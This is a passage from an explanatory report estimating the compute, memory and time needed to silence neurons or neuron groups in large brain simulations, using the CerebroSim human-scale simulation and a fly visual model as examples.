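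A backward pass might take only minutes. With $b = 4$ and one extra run for checkpointing, the total is about five and a half minutes on the same machine. The checkpoints would need about 10 gigabytes per GPU, which may be hard to find because memory already limits how many neurons each GPU can simulate. The pass could take far longer if computing a surrogate gradient meant processing every connection at every step.

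Generating 10,000 runs to train a proxy would take about eight days, and fitting the proxy would take additional time. Its queries would take little computing only if it were much smaller than the emulation. A rate proxy that kept every connection and updated all the firing rates every 10 ms would use each connection 100 times per simulated second. A spiking network firing at 7 Hz uses each one about 7 times, so the proxy would do about 14 times as much computing on connections.

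### CerebroSim

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest human-sized simulation, with 86 billion LIF neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that the machine reached 2.198 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) in the test that ranks the world's fastest computers.

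Each run took about 2,900 seconds of computation, or about 15,000 node-hours. Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity time each run simulated, so we don't know how much slower than real time CerebroSim runs. A silencing experiment would need another run for each neuron or group tested.

CerebroSim performed about 1% as many calculations per second as LineShine did in the ranking test. This fits Zanichelli and colleagues' view that memory and the links between processors, not raw processing power, limit simulations of mammalian brains. The average message between CerebroSim's processes is 357 bytes, whereas the network links work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by bundling messages and sending spikes early when the biological delay allows.

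Memory for a backward pass would be less of a problem on LineShine than on the GPUs. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, so 140 terabytes of checkpoints would use just over 1% of it. Even the full 6.9 petabytes for one simulated second might fit alongside the model, which needs at least 4,608 nodes.

However, CerebroSim is not an emulation of a person. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many neurons belong in each of 19,968 small volumes, called voxels, and how strongly the voxels connect. A scan averages over huge numbers of neurons and can't show which individual neurons connect, so the simulator chooses those connections, and their strengths and delays, at random. The connections never change with experience. Researchers therefore couldn't learn anything about a particular neuron in a person's brain by silencing one in CerebroSim.

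Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron spikes, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation of a particular person would have to store the actual wiring. At 8 bytes per connection, 100 trillion connections would take 800 terabytes. LineShine could hold that much, but nobody has the wiring data for a human brain.

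### Perturbing groups instead of neurons

Silencing whole groups of neurons reduces the number of runs without changing the emulation. In the fly visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, silencing each cell type would take 64 runs, instead of the 45,669 needed to silence each neuron. For the human brain, CerebroSim's voxels can serve as the groups. Its 18,432 cortical voxels contain about 870,000 neurons each, and its 1,536 other voxels contain about 46 million each.

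Investigators could also divide each cortical voxel by cell type and layer. A common model of a patch of cortex has eight such populations, which would give 147,456 groups, slightly more than the number of neurons in a fly brain. The table combines these numbers with the 65-second runs of the GPU simulation, so its times are arithmetic and assume one run per test:

| Unit silenced | Number of units | Each once | Every pair once |
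|---|---|---|---|
| Eight populations per cortical voxel | 147,456 | 111 days | 22,000 years |
| Voxels | 19,968 | 15 days | 410 years |
| Large regions | 400 | 7 hours | 60 days |

An investigator could start with large regions, then test only the voxels and populations inside the regions that matter. In the best case, finding one necessary neuron in a cortical voxel would take about 20 halvings, or 40 runs and 43 minutes. If thousands of neurons share a function and none is necessary by itself, the search stops at a group of them.

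Treating neurons as a group also hides differences between them. Suppose a population contains 1,000 neurons that favour a left turn and 1,000 that favour a right turn equally strongly. Silencing all 2,000 might leave the balance between left and right unchanged, although silencing only the left-turn or only the right-turn neurons would change the decision. Asis made a similar simplification when training the fly model to avoid an odour. The learning rule uses the average firing rate of 12 dopamine neurons as a single punishment signal, so the model can't show whether some of them matter more for learning than others.

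The loss is probably greater in a human brain than in a fly brain. Many fly cell types have only a few members with similar wiring, whereas a population of 109,000 cortical neurons could include cells involved in many different memories. Silencing the whole population also disturbs the rest of the brain far more than silencing one neuron.

Replacing each population with a few equations for its average activity takes less computation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* explains that such models make it practical to explore many settings, whereas one spiking model of a human hemisphere, with only millions of neurons, needs about 200 core-hours to simulate 10 seconds of activity. But the equations assume that the neurons in a population are alike, so they can't show which neurons stored a memory or tipped a decision.
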